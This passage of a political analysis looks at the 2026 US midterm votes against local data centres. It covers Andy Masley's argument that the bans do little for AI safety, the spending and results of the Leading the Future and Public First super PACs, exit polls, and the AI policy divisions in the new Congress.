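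The opponents mostly used zoning decisions, local referendums and pressure on councils, the same methods neighbours use to stop blocks of flats, power lines and wind farms. Abundance advocates, the part of the progress movement that wants to make homes and energy projects easier to build, have spent years trying to weaken these local vetoes. A safety advocate who shares that aim but supports a town's ban on data centres helps preserve a power that the town may next use against a solar farm.

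Andy Masley, an effective altruist who worries about advanced AI, argues that the campaign probably does nothing for safety and may harm it. He cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban on new data centres in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Bans in ten states would delay it by two to four days. Both figures assume that nobody builds the blocked centres elsewhere, though many would move.

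Developers train the most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knows of no local restriction that has affected any of them. The bans mostly limit the computers that answer customers' questions. AI would then become slower and more expensive for ordinary people while companies kept training more powerful models, so the public would understand less about what the newest ones can do. Companies might also spread their computers over many smaller buildings, which would make dangerous training runs harder to find.

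Masley is less sure how politicians will respond. He worries that if voters see a ban on data centres as the toughest position on AI, a candidate could support one, take the credit and leave the models unregulated. The next person to propose a safety law would then have to explain why a second AI bill was necessary.

He makes one large exception, for a national moratorium combined with export controls strict enough to stop China from catching up, which he thinks could be part of good AI policy. But Congress would have to enact it, and a Congress willing to go that far could regulate the training of dangerous models directly, without stopping a hospital from getting more computers.

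Masley also objects that much of the campaign relies on false claims about water and energy. He thinks people who make startling predictions about AI must be careful about simple facts, and he says nobody in effective altruism has asked him to keep quiet. He cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who sees the bans as a loss for the open access order, a society in which people can build and trade without first winning political favour.

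Other safety advocates have been more willing to use the public's anger. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that data centres represent people's fears about losing their jobs and paying more for energy. He thought Governor Greg Abbott of Texas might have done better in November if Abbott had supported a moratorium, and perhaps other restrictions on technology companies, earlier and more strongly. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) similarly treats these local disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI.

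Masley's evidence suggests the opposite. When the news site Heatmap asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed data centres, very few gave a reason that a safety advocate would recognise. In WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*, Angela Huffman, who campaigned for a ban in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she doesn't oppose AI but objects to tax breaks for developers and to how little say residents have had.

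Congress could deal with some of these complaints without giving every town a veto. Representative Greg Landsman's No Harm Data Centers Act would make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a broader bill that would change federal permitting and protect other customers from data centres' electricity costs. Abundance advocates and people worried mainly about their electricity bills could support both. Neither bill would address catastrophic risk, and quicker permits might even speed AI up, so safety advocates could gain nothing from laws that give their new allies much of what they want.

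### The rival political committees

Two networks of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules, and its donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter rules and received money from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared before officials had called two of Leading the Future's races.

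| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future had a success rate of 85%, compared with Public First's 59%, but it backed many candidates who were almost certain to win. It did badly in closer contests. It spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, it also spent over $500,000 on each of two losing House candidates, in North Carolina and Montana.

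The committees' biggest direct fight was the June Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Public First spent nearly a quarter of its money supporting him, and he lost. Leading the Future won, but the fight cost it donations. OpenAI's staff objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, later said he wouldn't give again.

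Leicht predicted in 2025 that Leading the Future would struggle to copy Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Few voters care about cryptocurrency, so a politician loses nothing by giving Fairshake what it wants. But a candidate can win votes by defying the AI industry. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds, the new Republican governor of Florida, who then supported the kind of state AI rules its donors oppose.

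Public First relied little on people who dislike technology. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the group spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina defeat a challenger from her left. Public First also backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who had introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Guardrails Alliance, a separate group with union support, ran the more populist campaign against the industry.

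Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, far more than either AI network. Democrats won easily anyway, so it is hard to credit either network with much of the overall result.

### What the voters decided

On November 3, voters in cities across the country approved 44 measures to restrict data centres, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The only measure that failed was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. It would only have required public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*).

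Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, and voters passed them all. Eleven were bans, which won about 73% of the vote on average, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. Conserve Ohio now wants to amend the state constitution to ban any data centre that uses more than 25 megawatts. It has collected about 150,000 signatures and will probably need more than 459,000.

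These votes are good evidence of what people want near their homes, although the measures were mostly in places where residents had already organised. They tell us little about voters' views on catastrophic risk. In WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), a reporter who covered the campaigns listed voters' concerns as energy costs, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials.

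The exit polls are harder to interpret. In NBC's poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. Candidates noticed these concerns. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned technology billionaires who warn of human extinction while building bunkers for themselves.

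But voters will call many things a major factor if a pollster asks about them one at a time. About nine in ten said the same of government corruption, according to CBS News (2026). When voters had to choose their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, called attempts to describe 2026 as an AI election "wish-casting". He has a reason to play the issue down, but CBS's figures mostly support him.

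NBC's question also combined AI with data centres. Someone who feared an engineered epidemic and someone who feared a higher electricity bill could both have answered "crucial", and the published results don't distinguish between them. Voters who expect AI to do harm are more likely to oppose data centres, but they may expect harm to jobs or children without having thought about loss of control.

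The results of individual races are also inconclusive. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, won a seat in Congress, while Bores lost his primary. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won too, but that law mainly concerned discrimination. The elections show that voters will support politicians who want to restrain AI companies, but not that they would choose a law on catastrophic risk over a cheaper electricity bill, because no race offered them that choice.

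### The new Congress

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They also won six more governorships, for a total of 30, so states may write a good deal of new AI law.

The new members disagree about AI policy, as the wider alliance does. Representative-elect William Lawrence of Michigan campaigned mainly against local data centres and wants a pause on AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's new senator, wants to ban superintelligence and stop AI systems from designing more capable ones. Wiener proposes transparency rules, independently verified safety standards and protection for whistleblowers, and a company could comply with all of these while continuing to develop AI.

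Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even if all the Democrats agreed, they would need four Republicans. That favours proposals narrow enough for both parties to support. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican, which plans to help write bills, investigate serious AI failures and brief Congress on them. But the FRONTIER Act, which has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, hasn't yet had a vote in committee, while the permitting bill, with its protections for electricity customers, has already won 73 votes in the Senate.
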